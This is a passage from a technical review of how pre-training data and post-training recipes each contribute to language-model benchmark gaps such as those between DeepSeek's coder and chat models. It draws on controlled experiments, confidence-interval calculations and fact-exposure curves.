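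The last three rows have the same Shapley split but lead to different decisions. If the developer of model B could change only one stage, the model would gain 0, 3 or 6 points, depending on the row. A Shapley split should therefore be reported with the interaction between stages. Zhang and colleagues propose an estimation method that avoids retraining, but it cannot estimate this interaction. It adds up the estimated effects of individual updates, so the estimated effect of removing two stages always equals the sum of their separate effects.

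More elaborate statistics cannot make up for the missing models either. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five training ingredients, each switched on or off in small language models, using 16 of the 32 possible configurations. These were chosen so that the effects of single ingredients and pairs could be separated from one another and were mixed only with effects involving three or more ingredients. With only two factors, pre-training and alignment, half of the combinations means two models. If those two are A and B, the stages always change together, and no analysis of the scores can separate their effects.

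### What base-model scores add

Many reports also give scores for the base models, which show whether a gap existed before post-training. These scores do not fill the missing cells, because a base model has had neither recipe. Testers also usually prompt base models and chat models differently, so a change in score between the two reflects both the training and the difference in prompting. Comparing one base model with another avoids that problem, but the gap between base models predicts the gap between chat models only if the same recipe changes both models' scores by the same amount.

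Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, report a case where it did not. They trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. They trained one model on only a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code, and for the others they replaced 20% of the tokens with worked questions and answers. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same long, high-quality reasoning examples. Their MMLU scores were as follows:

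| Reasoning data in pre-training | Base model | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.67 | 52.14 |
| Small set of long, high-quality examples | 61.45 | 62.90 |
| That set plus a large, varied one | 65.42 | 73.49 |

The models in the top two rows were level as base models but almost 11 points apart after identical fine-tuning. The gap between the top and bottom rows grew from under 4 points to 21, then to nearly 32 after reinforcement learning. The fall from 61.67 to 52.14 may be partly due to different test settings between the columns, but the settings were the same for all models within a column. The base scores alone would have led to the conclusion that the small reasoning set made no difference to MMLU.

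The gap may have widened for reasons other than knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, random guessing scores 25%. After fine-tuning, the model without reasoning data scored 15.9% and the one with the small set scored 8.5%. Chance cannot plausibly explain a score that low. The grading program probably couldn't read many of the answers, for example because the reasoning ran on too long. If this also happened on MMLU, part of the pre-training effect was that the model could finish its answers after this particular fine-tuning.

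### Differences that come with a stage

Even four complete cells would show only which stage is responsible for a gap. Two base models often differ in architecture and tokenization as well as pre-training data, so tracing a TriviaQA gap to the base model would not show that web text caused it.

Post-training also combines several factors. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) treats a recipe as the training method, the data, the trainer's selection of examples and any formatting habits that come with them. In its comparisons on a shared base, the largest observed contributor was reasoning distillation, or training on another model's written-out reasoning. Distillation is hard to assign to one stage because a teacher's answers can be used at either stage. Akter and colleagues, for example, used the same teacher-written examples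 in pre-training and in fine-tuning. If a chat model gains from a strong teacher, attributing the gain to "alignment" obscures the teacher's contribution.

The starting model may itself have had post-training. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the effect of training data from that of the starting model in a field where each developer had combined its own data with a different starting model. They trained three chat models with about 7 billion parameters on the data published for Table-GPT, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On a test of finding the right column in a spreadsheet, the three scored 25.3, 29.3 and 45.2, compared with 71.3 for Table-GPT. The data alone did not produce Table-GPT's score. GPT-3.5 was probably the main reason for it, but this result doesn't show how much came from GPT-3.5's pre-training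 and how much from its earlier alignment.

Grading can also favour one cell over another. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports the effect of training three code models on the same 100,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, the two models with no earlier post-training tended to keep writing after the correct completion, which an exact-match test counts as an error. Cutting their output to the length of the reference answer recovered a large part of their score. The fine-tuned versions still scored higher, but by a smaller margin, because some of their apparent gain had come from learning when to stop.

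"The same recipe" is also ambiguous when applied to two bases. In reinforcement learning for general chat, a reward model often scores the answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained one starting model with 17 different reward models. Decent reward models from the starting model's lineage gave similarly good results, while some of the most accurate ones from another lineage often failed to improve it. The mismatch appeared even between two post-trained lines that both descend from Meta's Llama 3.1. If an experimenter fills a missing cell by moving a recipe unchanged to another base, a low score may reflect this mismatch. Building a new reward model from each base would avoid it, but the recipes would then share only a procedure, not every component. Experimenters should report whether they kept the components or only the procedure the same, since the interaction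 between base and recipe may differ between the two.

### How much of a gap could be chance

A small gap may not need any explanation by stage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample of all those that could have been in it. If a model answers a fraction s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n).

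An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives the usual 95% confidence interval. For the difference between two models, an unpaired analysis combines the two errors:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

If the models answered the same questions, a paired analysis is more precise. Hard questions lower both scores, and the subtraction removes this shared variation:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

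where r is the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions. Calculating r requires question-level results, which model reports seldom include.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions. For the larger DeepSeek pair, which scored 38.90 and 36.92, the standard errors are about 1.7 points each. The unpaired standard error of the 1.98-point difference is 2.4, and the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +6.7. If the two models' scores on the same questions had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to between −1.4 and +5.3. It would exclude zero only if the correlation exceeded about 0.83. These calculations use the formula for right-or-wrong answers, which somewhat overstates the standard errors here because AlpacaEval's judge can award part of a win and, as Miller points out, fractional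 scores vary less. Still, the published figures do not establish that the chat model was better, so they leave very little to attribute to alignment.

MT-Bench is smaller still, with 80 conversations of two turns each. The two turns of a conversation are related, so the safe sample size is 80, not 160. On the benchmark's ten-point scale, the 236B chat model's lead of 0.20 would be statistically significant only if the per-conversation difference between the models had a standard deviation below about 0.9 points.

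The choice of questions is much less likely to explain the gaps on factual questions. The smaller DeepSeek pair scored 65.2 and 59.5 on TriviaQA, and the unpaired interval for that gap excludes zero on any test of more than about 550 questions, which is less than 1% of TriviaQA's 95,000. Harada and colleagues list 3,610 test questions for Natural Questions. If DeepSeek used the same set, the coder model's 4.7-point deficit has an unpaired standard error of 1.1 points, so it is more than four standard errors from zero.

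These formulas leave out some sources of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the Natural Questions gap would shrink to between 1.7 and 2.5 standard errors. Training adds variation too, because two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds produce different models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B under two recipes. How often a run failed to reach the required quality depended on the whole recipe, so the base model alone was a poor predictor of the risk. Reducing this uncertainty requires more training runs rather than more test questions.

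A four-cell design also changes the precision of the estimates. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 1.7 points, as on AlpacaEval, the Shapley share of one stage also has an unpaired standard error of 1.7 points, because it averages two comparisons. A single comparison has a larger error of 2.4 points. The interaction combines the errors of all four scores, so its standard error is 3.4 points, and an estimate smaller than about 6.7 points would not be statistically significant. An experiment of this size could easily miss an interaction larger than the gap it was meant to explain.

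### Experiments that cross bases with recipes

Releasing checkpoints from every training stage does not by itself fill the four cells. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses checkpoints from the base model through reinforcement learning for three models: two sizes of Llama 3.1 with the Tülu 3 recipe, and OLMo 2 with its own recipe. These checkpoints allow a comparison before and after post-training within each family, but the paper does not include either family's base with the other's recipe.

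Akter and colleagues did cross the two stages, but they do not report every cell. For the model without reasoning data, they give the average score over its fine-tuning sets (26.6) and the score with the long, high-quality set (29.9). If that average covers three fine-tuning sets, as it does for the other models, the remaining two must average 25.0. This completes the table, in which the scores are averages over tests of mathematics, science, code and instruction following.

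| | Fine-tuned on large sets of mixed quality | Fine-tuned on long, high-quality examples |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning data in pre-training | 25.0 | 29.9 |
| Reasoning data in pre-training (average of three models) | 31.4 | 45.0 |

The gap between the lowest and highest cells is 20.0 points. Pre-training accounts for 6.4 of those points if it is changed first and 15.1 if it is changed last. The difference of 8.7 points is the interaction, and the Shapley split assigns 10.7 points to pre-training and 9.3 to post-training. A developer who published only the two extreme models could attribute either a third or three quarters of the gap to pre-training, and each figure would be correct for one order of changes. The models share an architecture, which removes a major confound, but the experiment varied reasoning data and the tests mostly measure reasoning. The experiment provides no estimate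 for TriviaQA or AlpacaEval.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on both their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to answer differently when a question mentions an irrelevant number. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well the models form groups, with a maximum of 1, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the base had the stronger influence but did not determine the pattern. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and the result may not carry over to benchmark scores.

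The closest match to the disputed benchmarks comes from Harada and colleagues, who fine-tuned ten base models on ten instruction datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Their tests included Natural Questions, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Any two bases and any two datasets form a four-cell design, so the study contains 2,025 such designs. The general pattern was similar across bases, but two datasets that complemented each other on one base could conflict on another, so interactions occur in ordinary fine-tuning as well as with long reasoning examples. The paper shows individual results only as charts of relative change, so readers cannot calculate exact splits. The bases also came from different developers and differed in much more than web text, and the post-training was a short round of supervised fine-tuning, without preference training or reinforcement learning.

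Testing the explanations for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 requires an experiment that independently varies the amount of web text in pre-training and whether the model receives general-purpose alignment. No such experiment appears to have been published.

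## Experiments that change only the pre-training data

Several groups have run part of the missing experiment. They train two or more base models on different data with the same architecture and training budget, then give every model the same post-training or none. This fills one column of the four-cell table, so it measures the effect of pre-training under a single post-training recipe but not the interaction between pre-training and post-training. The phrase "less web data" in DeepSeek's explanation can mean at least four things, and whether these results bear on the explanation depends on which is meant.

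### Four meanings of "less web data"

Suppose a model trains on T tokens in total, a share s of them is web text, and a given fact appears r times per web token. The number of exposures, or times the model meets the fact during training, is

n = T × s × r.

"Less web data" could mean fewer web tokens (a lower T × s), a smaller share (a lower s) or fewer exposures per fact (a lower n). It could also mean that the web text came earlier and other material later, which changes none of these quantities. DeepSeek's 16B pair shows how much these meanings can differ. The table below uses the same assumptions as the earlier token counts and treats the whole general corpus as web text.

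| Meaning | 16B chat | 16B coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of general text | 5.7 trillion | 6.0 trillion |
| General text as a share of all training | 100% | 59% |
| Average exposures per fact, relative to the chat model | 1 | About 1.05 |
| General text as a share of training after the common checkpoint | 100% | 30% |

The coder model had slightly more web data when measured by tokens and exposures, but much less when measured by share of the training data and placement in the run. Most experiments do not separate these four measures. Replacing web text with code in a fixed budget lowers the web text's tokens, share and exposures together. Adding code evenly throughout a longer run lowers only the web text's share, and reordering the same documents changes only their placement.

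### Removing web text from a mixture

The most direct approach is to remove the web text. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) did this in *MixtureVitae*, using a corpus of 211 billion tokens drawn mainly from permissively licensed sources. The corpus combines web pages, selected sources such as encyclopedias, scientific papers and code, and a large set of instructions, worked reasoning and mathematics. At a scale of 100 billion training tokens, they trained one model on the full mixture, one without the web pages, and one without the instructions and mathematics. They tested these base models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MBPP (short programming tasks) and IFEval (explicit instructions about the form of an answer).

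| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 47% | 34% | 14% |
| Without web pages | 41% | 33% | 18% |
| Without instructions and mathematics | 3% | 14% | 19% |

Removing the web pages lowered the model's score by 6 points on GSM8K and by almost nothing on MBPP. It also lowered the average on ten other tests, including MMLU, but by less than removing the instructions did. None of these tests resembles TriviaQA, so the experiment doesn't show how many facts the model lost along with the web pages. The GSM8K score probably collapsed without the instruction data because that data included GSM8K's own training questions.

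Nguyen and colleagues also removed English Wikipedia articles about films, sporting events and living people from this corpus, to limit how much a model memorises about individuals. A trivia question about *The Guns of Navarone* depends on such pages. A filter like this hardly changes the token count, but it can bring r close to zero for many of the facts TriviaQA tests. Models trained on two corpora with equal amounts of web text can therefore get very different trivia scores.

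Nguyen and colleagues also compared whole corpora, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of each with the same architecture and settings. The model trained on their mixture scored 53% on GSM8K, while models trained on seven other corpora scored between 2% and 6%. On MMLU, most of the others stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The mixture contains an instruction collection that the team had partly recast as multiple-choice questions, so some of its MMLU lead may reflect practice with the format. A model trained on filtered web text caught up with the mixture's model on MMLU after about 260 billion tokens and then overtook it, so web text can also produce the skill, though later in training.

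### Instruction data in the decay phase

A much smaller change to the mixture can have effects of similar size. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, a base model that the Chinese video platform Bilibili trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English. The team ran two branches of 50,000 steps each from one checkpoint, saved before the learning rate began to fall. The "pure" branch trained on natural text, with extra weight on books, papers and encyclopedias. The "boost" branch followed the same recipe but added 7% instruction data. If the batches held 4 million tokens, as in the main run, each branch trained on 200 billion tokens, including about 14 billion tokens of instructions in the boost branch.

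| Test | Pure | Boost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.46 |
| C-Eval | 43.61 | 52.41 | +8.80 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.82 |
| GSM8K | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.08 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.09 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text) | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.41 |

The boost branch had slightly less natural text and still gained more than 7 points on MMLU, which exceeds the 4.4 points by which DeepSeek's 16B coder model led its chat counterpart on the same test. Models can learn facts as well as formats from instructions, so the gain may not come entirely from learning the format. Even so, an MMLU gap of this size between two base models does not imply that one trained on more or better web text.

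The loss on HellaSwag is less certain. Li and colleagues also released a full pure model and a full boost model, and of these the boost model scored higher, at 80.69 against 62.63. They give no reason for the reversal. The released models had a longer decay phase, of 400 billion tokens, with an unstated proportion of instruction data, which may have contributed. The scoring may have contributed too. For the released models, the team scored HellaSwag both by the probability of the answer's text and by the probability of its letter, and reported the higher result. Scoring by letter can favour a model trained on lettered questions.

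These results blur the boundary between pre-training and post-training. Li and colleagues point out that public reports rarely state whether pre-training included instruction data. Where it did, the "base model" has already trained on some of the material that developers otherwise use in post-training. A comparison of two base models then measures the combined effect of the raw text and the instruction data, and a four-cell design would attribute both to pre-training. Some of the benefit of the instruction data may come from test-task training, which means training on material that resembles a benchmark's task or format without containing its questions. Test-task training also distorts statistical comparisons across released models.

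The Index run also shows how unevenly scores rise with the volume of training text. MMLU stayed around 26, close to guessing, during the first trillion tokens, then rose to about 33 between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion, with no change in the mixture or the learning rate. The apparent effect of more text on MMLU would therefore have been nil in a comparison at one trillion tokens and large in one made slightly later. Li and colleagues cannot explain the jump.

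### Wikipedia, PDFs and synthetic text

The experiments so far scored base models and did not test recall of facts. In *It's All Training* (2026), a team from PleIAs and several European universities tested recall and gave two of its models the same post-training. The team trained three models of about 600 million parameters each, identical except for their training text. One was trained on English Wikipedia, another on educational PDFs, and the third on SYNTH, a corpus of questions, answers and reasoning that language models had written from about 58,700 articles, nearly all from Wikipedia.

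The Wikipedia and PDF models produced no valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the team fine-tuned both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions. The team did not post-train the SYNTH model because its corpus already consisted of questions and answers.

| Pre-training text | Different tokens | Passes | Post-training | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 short-answer tests |
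|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 9 billion | 17 | Conversations and multiple choice | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | 130 billion | 1.2 | Conversations and multiple choice | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | Almost 80 billion | 2 | None | 42.2 | 24.3 |

Only the Wikipedia and PDF models allow a strict comparison of pre-training data. Both processed about the same number of tokens, but the PDF collection held 14 times as much unique text. The PDF model averaged 3.3 points higher on the eight short-answer tests, five of which, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, measure factual recall. Both models scored near chance on multiple choice, so those tests cannot distinguish them. The short-answer gap is weak evidence that new documents help more than repeated ones, because the collections also cover different subjects and the team ran each model only once. The published averages also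 do not show whether the gain came from factual recall or from the other three tests.

The SYNTH model's lead is much larger, although its source articles are a small part of Wikipedia. Its training data repeated the same facts in many different questions, and the test questions had a similar form, so either the varied repetition or the familiar format could explain the lead. Brief fine-tuning on the format was not enough for the other two models, which still scored 24.0 and 25.6 on MMLU. But this fine-tuning used only about 100 million tokens of conversations and questions, repeated three times, while the Index boost branch was trained on about 14 billion tokens of instructions.

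In a further run, the team retrained the SYNTH model without the reasoning that preceded each answer in the synthetic text, and matched the tokens, the number of steps, the examples and the random seed. Scores on the five tests of recalled facts changed by half a point on average, and TriviaQA was slightly higher without the reasoning (25.3 against 24.0). The score on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell from 42.6 to 33.5, and the score on a test about nuclear science fell from 45 to 35. Pre-training data can thus change how well a model answers open questions while its factual recall stays almost the same. The rule that facts come from pre-training and manner from alignment does not predict this.

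### How recall grows with the number of exposures

If exposures per fact matter most, recall should rise with the number of times a fact appears in the corpus. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues estimated how common a fact was by counting documents. More recently, researchers have trained models on a corpus small enough to annotate in full.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, with four architectures and 172 to 432 million parameters, on the same 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They counted an exposure whenever one sentence named both parts of a fact, such as "Boeing 747" and its manufacturer. To test a fact, they wrote a statement for each possible answer, such as that the capital of Uganda is Kampala or that it is Paris, and took the statement to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice. The models were right 26%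 to 33% of the time on facts with fewer than 1,024 exposures, and 79% to 89% of the time on facts with 1,024 or more.

Christoph and colleagues describe the relation with the curve

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α),

where F(x) is the probability of a correct answer after x exposures, L₀ is an error rate that no amount of exposure removes, x₀ sets the error rate at zero exposures, and α measures how quickly a model learns. They fitted L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88 for all the models together, and a separate α for each. The best learner, a model of 360 million parameters with the Llama architecture, had an α of 0.120. For this model the curve gives the following probabilities:

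| Exposures | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 62% |

The 12% accuracy at zero exposures reflects mentions missed by the count and correct guesses. Beyond the first few exposures, each tenfold increase removes about 24% of the remaining errors. The curve underestimates accuracy on very common facts, since the same model correctly answered 85% of those with 1,024 or more exposures.

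This gives a rough estimate of how much DeepSeek's missing text could have mattered. At 236B, the coder model trained on about a quarter less general text than the chat model. With an α of 0.120, a quarter fewer exposures would raise the error rate by less than 4%, which on TriviaQA means from 13.3% to about 13.8%. The coder model's actual error rate was 17.7%, which would require an α of about 0.95. The larger Llama model in this experiment did learn faster than the smaller one, with an α of 0.120 compared with 0.103. A model several hundred times as large could have a much higher value, so the calculation does not refute the volume explanation, but a modest difference in volume would need an unusually steep curve to produce a gap of 4 to 6 points.

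In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) counted mentions more carefully by annotating English Wikipedia so that "Buffalo Bills", "the Bills" and "the team" all count as the same football club, while "Buffalo" can still refer to the city. They then trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on one to six passes over the 3.6 billion tokens. The models answered 7.4% of the questions in PopQA correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted success better than the other measures they compared, including counts for either one alone and Wikipedia page views.

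The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B has nearly the same architecture and size as the models of Gottesman and colleagues, but the institute trained it on roughly 4 trillion tokens of mixed data, more than 180 times as many as in their longest run. It scored 13.9% on PopQA overall and 74% on the frequent pairs. In relative terms, overall accuracy nearly doubled, while accuracy on frequent facts rose by an eighth. Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to rare facts. The number of web tokens should therefore matter more on a test of obscure facts than on one about well-known people and places.

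The two studies found different effects of model size. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts but no better on the most common ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and made little difference below that. The different test formats probably explain much of this. When a model chooses among given answers, partial knowledge of a rare fact can raise its score, and common facts leave little room for improvement. PopQA requires the model to produce the answer itself, so partial knowledge usually doesn't help.

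Both studies compare common facts with rare facts inside the same corpus, so common facts could also be easier for other reasons, such as better-known names. As a further check, the PleIAs team compared seen with unseen subjects. It asked a larger SYNTH model, with 13 billion parameters, what it knew about 500 subjects from its source articles and 600 subjects outside them. When the model attempted an answer, 82% of its checkable claims were correct for the seen subjects and 62% for the unseen ones. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar number of parameters per token, scored about 81% to 83% on both groups, so the unseen subjects were not simply harder. The SYNTH model also declined to answer for about 67% of the unseen subjects and 20% of the seen ones, although its training data had included examples of refusing and hedging.

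### The same documents in a different order

The order of the pre-training text can change a model's benchmark score even when the text itself stays the same. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a model with 2 billion parameters. All versions had the same first phase of 439 billion tokens and drew on the same pool of text for a second phase of 960 billion. For one version, the team shuffled the pool. For another, they sorted the documents within each source by quality score, where one existed, so that the highest-scoring ones came last. With the same learning-rate schedule, sorting raised the average over 15 tests from 55.99 to 57.17. The final version also held the learning rate constant near the end and averaged six late checkpoints, which raised the score to 57.81.

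Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the shuffled and final versions on identical data, repeating each comparison with three data orders.

| Fine-tuning data | Test | Shuffled | Sorted, final version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics and some instructions | GSM8K | 66.9 | 68.7 | +1.8 |
| Larger set of mathematics and code | GSM8K | 74.1 | 76.1 | +2.0 |
| Tülu 3 mixture of many subjects | Average of 15 tests | 54.0 | 55.1 | +1.2 |
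| Tülu 3 mixture of many subjects | MMLU | 54.0 | 55.8 | +1.8 |
| Tülu 3 mixture of many subjects | GSM8K | 59.9 | 59.2 | −0.7 |

The difference mostly survived post-training, so the sorted data is unlikely to have given only a temporary advantage at the end of pre-training. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the later documents may contain some benchmark questions and that they did not check the whole corpus for them. The two fine-tuned versions also differ in their late learning rate and in checkpoint averaging, so only the comparison between base models isolates the effect of data order.

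The GSM8K rows contain an interaction of the kind defined earlier. The final version led by 1.8 points after fine-tuning on school mathematics and trailed by 0.7 after the broad mixture, a swing of 2.5 points. The test procedures differed between the two settings, so the fine-tuning data may not fully explain the swing. Still, two developers who each tried a different one of these mixtures would have reached opposite conclusions about which pre-training recipe suits GSM8K.

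The effect of placement also depends on the learning rate. Li and colleagues raised the proportion of curated text in the last tenth of training under two learning-rate schedules. The change helped when the rate stayed high until that point and then fell. When the rate fell gradually throughout training, the same change slightly reduced the score, perhaps because the rate was by then too low for the model to adapt. Their experiment also increased the total amount of curated text, so it isolates placement less cleanly than the sorted documents do.

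These results make the placement of data in pre-training a credible alternative to its volume as an explanation for the DeepSeek gap, because the coder models' pre-training ended mostly on code and mathematics. But neither Luo and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured recalled facts, so the size of any effect on TriviaQA is unknown.

### Dilution and forgetting in continued pre-training

The code and mathematics in DeepSeek's continued pre-training could have overwritten stored facts or taken up capacity that new ones needed.

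An experiment on artificial data supports the capacity explanation. As *It's All Training* recounts, Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2024 that mixing one part useful facts with seven parts junk reduced a model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. If the model saw the useful facts equally often with and without the junk, the reduction came entirely from their smaller share of the data. But code is not junk, and general text made up 30% of DeepSeek's continued pre-training, whereas the useful facts made up only an eighth of the mixture. The result shows that dilution can matter a great deal, but not how much it mattered for the coder models.

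Models also forget facts in ordinary pre-training. Gottesman and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and recorded which PopQA facts it had gained or lost since the previous test. It both learned and forgot common facts more often than rare ones, and it forgot 5.2% of facts with more than 1,000 joint mentions. The model was trained only on Wikipedia, so a lost fact is not by itself evidence that code or mathematics displaced it. The model learned most in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest.

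Luo and colleagues came closer to testing continued pre-training on code. To choose their data, they took one checkpoint of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B and trained it for 2,000 steps on each of many candidate sources, raising that source's share of the data to 80%. They scored each model on 15 tests. Models trained on the sources that helped most with code tended to do worse on general tests, and this trade-off was weaker for mathematics. If the trade-off extends to stored facts, DeepSeek's continued training would have reduced factual knowledge mainly because 60% of the data was code, rather than because 10% was mathematics. But the general tests measure reasoning and reading as well as knowledge, and 2,000 steps is a very short run.

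The same trials showed that web text varies a lot within a single source. The highest-rated slice of one web corpus ranked third among the candidates by average score, while a slice a quarter of the way down the ratings ranked eleventh. For their second phase, Luo and colleagues kept only about the top 5% of that corpus.

Continued training can add facts too. The PleIAs team trained its 600-million-parameter model further on about 460 million synthetic tokens about telecommunications. Accuracy on a telecoms question set rose from 41.6% to 56.7%, but the team did not report whether the model lost general knowledge. To test the forgetting explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of one checkpoint further, one on code and the other on an equal number of tokens of general text, then ask both models the same factual questions. At the prices Luo and colleagues give, computing for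 two runs of 960 billion tokens would cost about $10,000.

### Small models and few recall tests

The table compares the experiments by the features that a test of DeepSeek's TriviaQA explanation would need.

| Source | Parameters in the main comparison | Test of recalled facts | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Up to 1.7 billion | No | None |
| Li and colleagues | 1.9 billion | No | None for the pure and boost branches |
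| *It's All Training* | 0.6 billion | Yes | Identical for the Wikipedia and PDF models |
| Christoph and colleagues | Up to 0.43 billion | Yes | None |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Up to 1 billion | Yes | None |
| Luo and colleagues | 2 billion | No | Identical |

Only the PleIAs comparison tests recall of facts in models with identical post-training, and it used a model with 600 million parameters, about a twenty-seventh as many as the models in DeepSeek's smaller pair. Different kinds of text compete more for space in a model with less capacity. The 130 billion tokens of PDFs may contain far more facts than a model this small can store, so adding text could have little effect on it where it would help a larger model.

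Scores from base models are also a poor guide to gaps between chat models, as the fine-tuning experiment by Akter and colleagues showed. Post-training could likewise change the exposure curves and the gap between the two Index branches. Bilibili turned its released boost model into a chat model, but Li and colleagues report no chat version of the pure model to compare it with. These experiments also reveal little about variation between pre-training runs. Luo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning three times but pre-trained each version only once, so their ranges leave out any difference a second pre-training run would have made.

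## Experiments that change only the post-training: factual questions

Researchers have also run the opposite experiment, keeping the starting model fixed and changing only its later training. This fills one row of the four-cell table. The later training has raised a model's TriviaQA score by up to 11 points and lowered it by almost 30. If facts came from pre-training alone, all the models in such a row would score about the same.

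### Reinforcement learning on factual questions

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains. They further trained three released chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5) on factual questions. The models had to answer with a single name or phrase, without reasoning first. Each model wrote five answers per training question, and a judge model, Qwen 2.5 72B, gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched the reference in meaning and 0 to all others.

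The team wanted to measure recall of facts the models already had, so it removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. A program searched for similar pairs, and the judge model decided whether both questions asked for the same fact. This removed 511 of 11,313 test questions from TriviaQA and 310 of 3,610 from Natural Questions. Test questions that asked for a different fact about the same person as a training question stayed in.

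Yang and colleagues also trained copies of the same models on the same questions in three other ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce the reference answers. In direct preference optimisation, each model learned to prefer the reference answer to its own most frequent wrong answer out of 16 attempts. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote five answers to each question, and the team fine-tuned it on a correct one if there was one. They repeated this cycle up to 15 times. The table gives the change in percentage points from each starting score.

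| Test | Model | Starting score | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Rejection fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | −1.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +6.4 |
| TriviaQA | OLMo 2 7B | 54.9 | +2.8 | +0.8 | +4.8 | +11.0 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.3 | +10.6 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +6.6 | +16.2 |
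| Natural Questions | OLMo 2 7B | 22.8 | +2.6 | +0.3 | +2.5 | +14.1 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.4 | +2.3 | +1.5 | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5 | +6.0 | +1.0 | +4.2 | +7.9 |
| PopQA | OLMo 2 7B | 21.1 | +4.7 | +0.2 | +4.9 | +6.4 |
| PopQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.0 | +5.1 | +0.9 | +4.2 | +5.3 |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| SimpleQA | OLMo 2 7B | 3.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
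| SimpleQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions far more than the other methods did. On PopQA, supervised fine-tuning improved scores almost as much as reinforcement learning. No method changed SimpleQA scores by as much as a point. The starting models answered about one SimpleQA question in twenty correctly, so most groups of five answers contained no correct answer to reinforce.

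The gains did not shrink much with model size. On Natural Questions, reinforcement learning raised Qwen 2.5 72B's score from 34.6 to 49.6. The 7B model scored 34.1 after reinforcement learning, almost matching the 72B model's original score. Someone comparing only those two scores would think the models stored about the same number of facts, although the 72B model has ten times as many parameters.

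Some of the measured improvement probably came from the grading. Yang and colleagues checked the judge against human annotators on 100 answers from before the reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. The judge never accepted an answer that the annotators rejected, but it rejected 11 of the 56 answers they considered correct before the training and only 5 of 64 afterwards. Correct answers therefore rose from 45 to 59 by the judge's count and from 56 to 64 by the annotators'. The samples are too small to show how much of the full gain came from grading, but they suggest that the models learned both to recall more answers and to phrase them more recognisably. Either change would raise a benchmark score.

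### Answers that were already within reach

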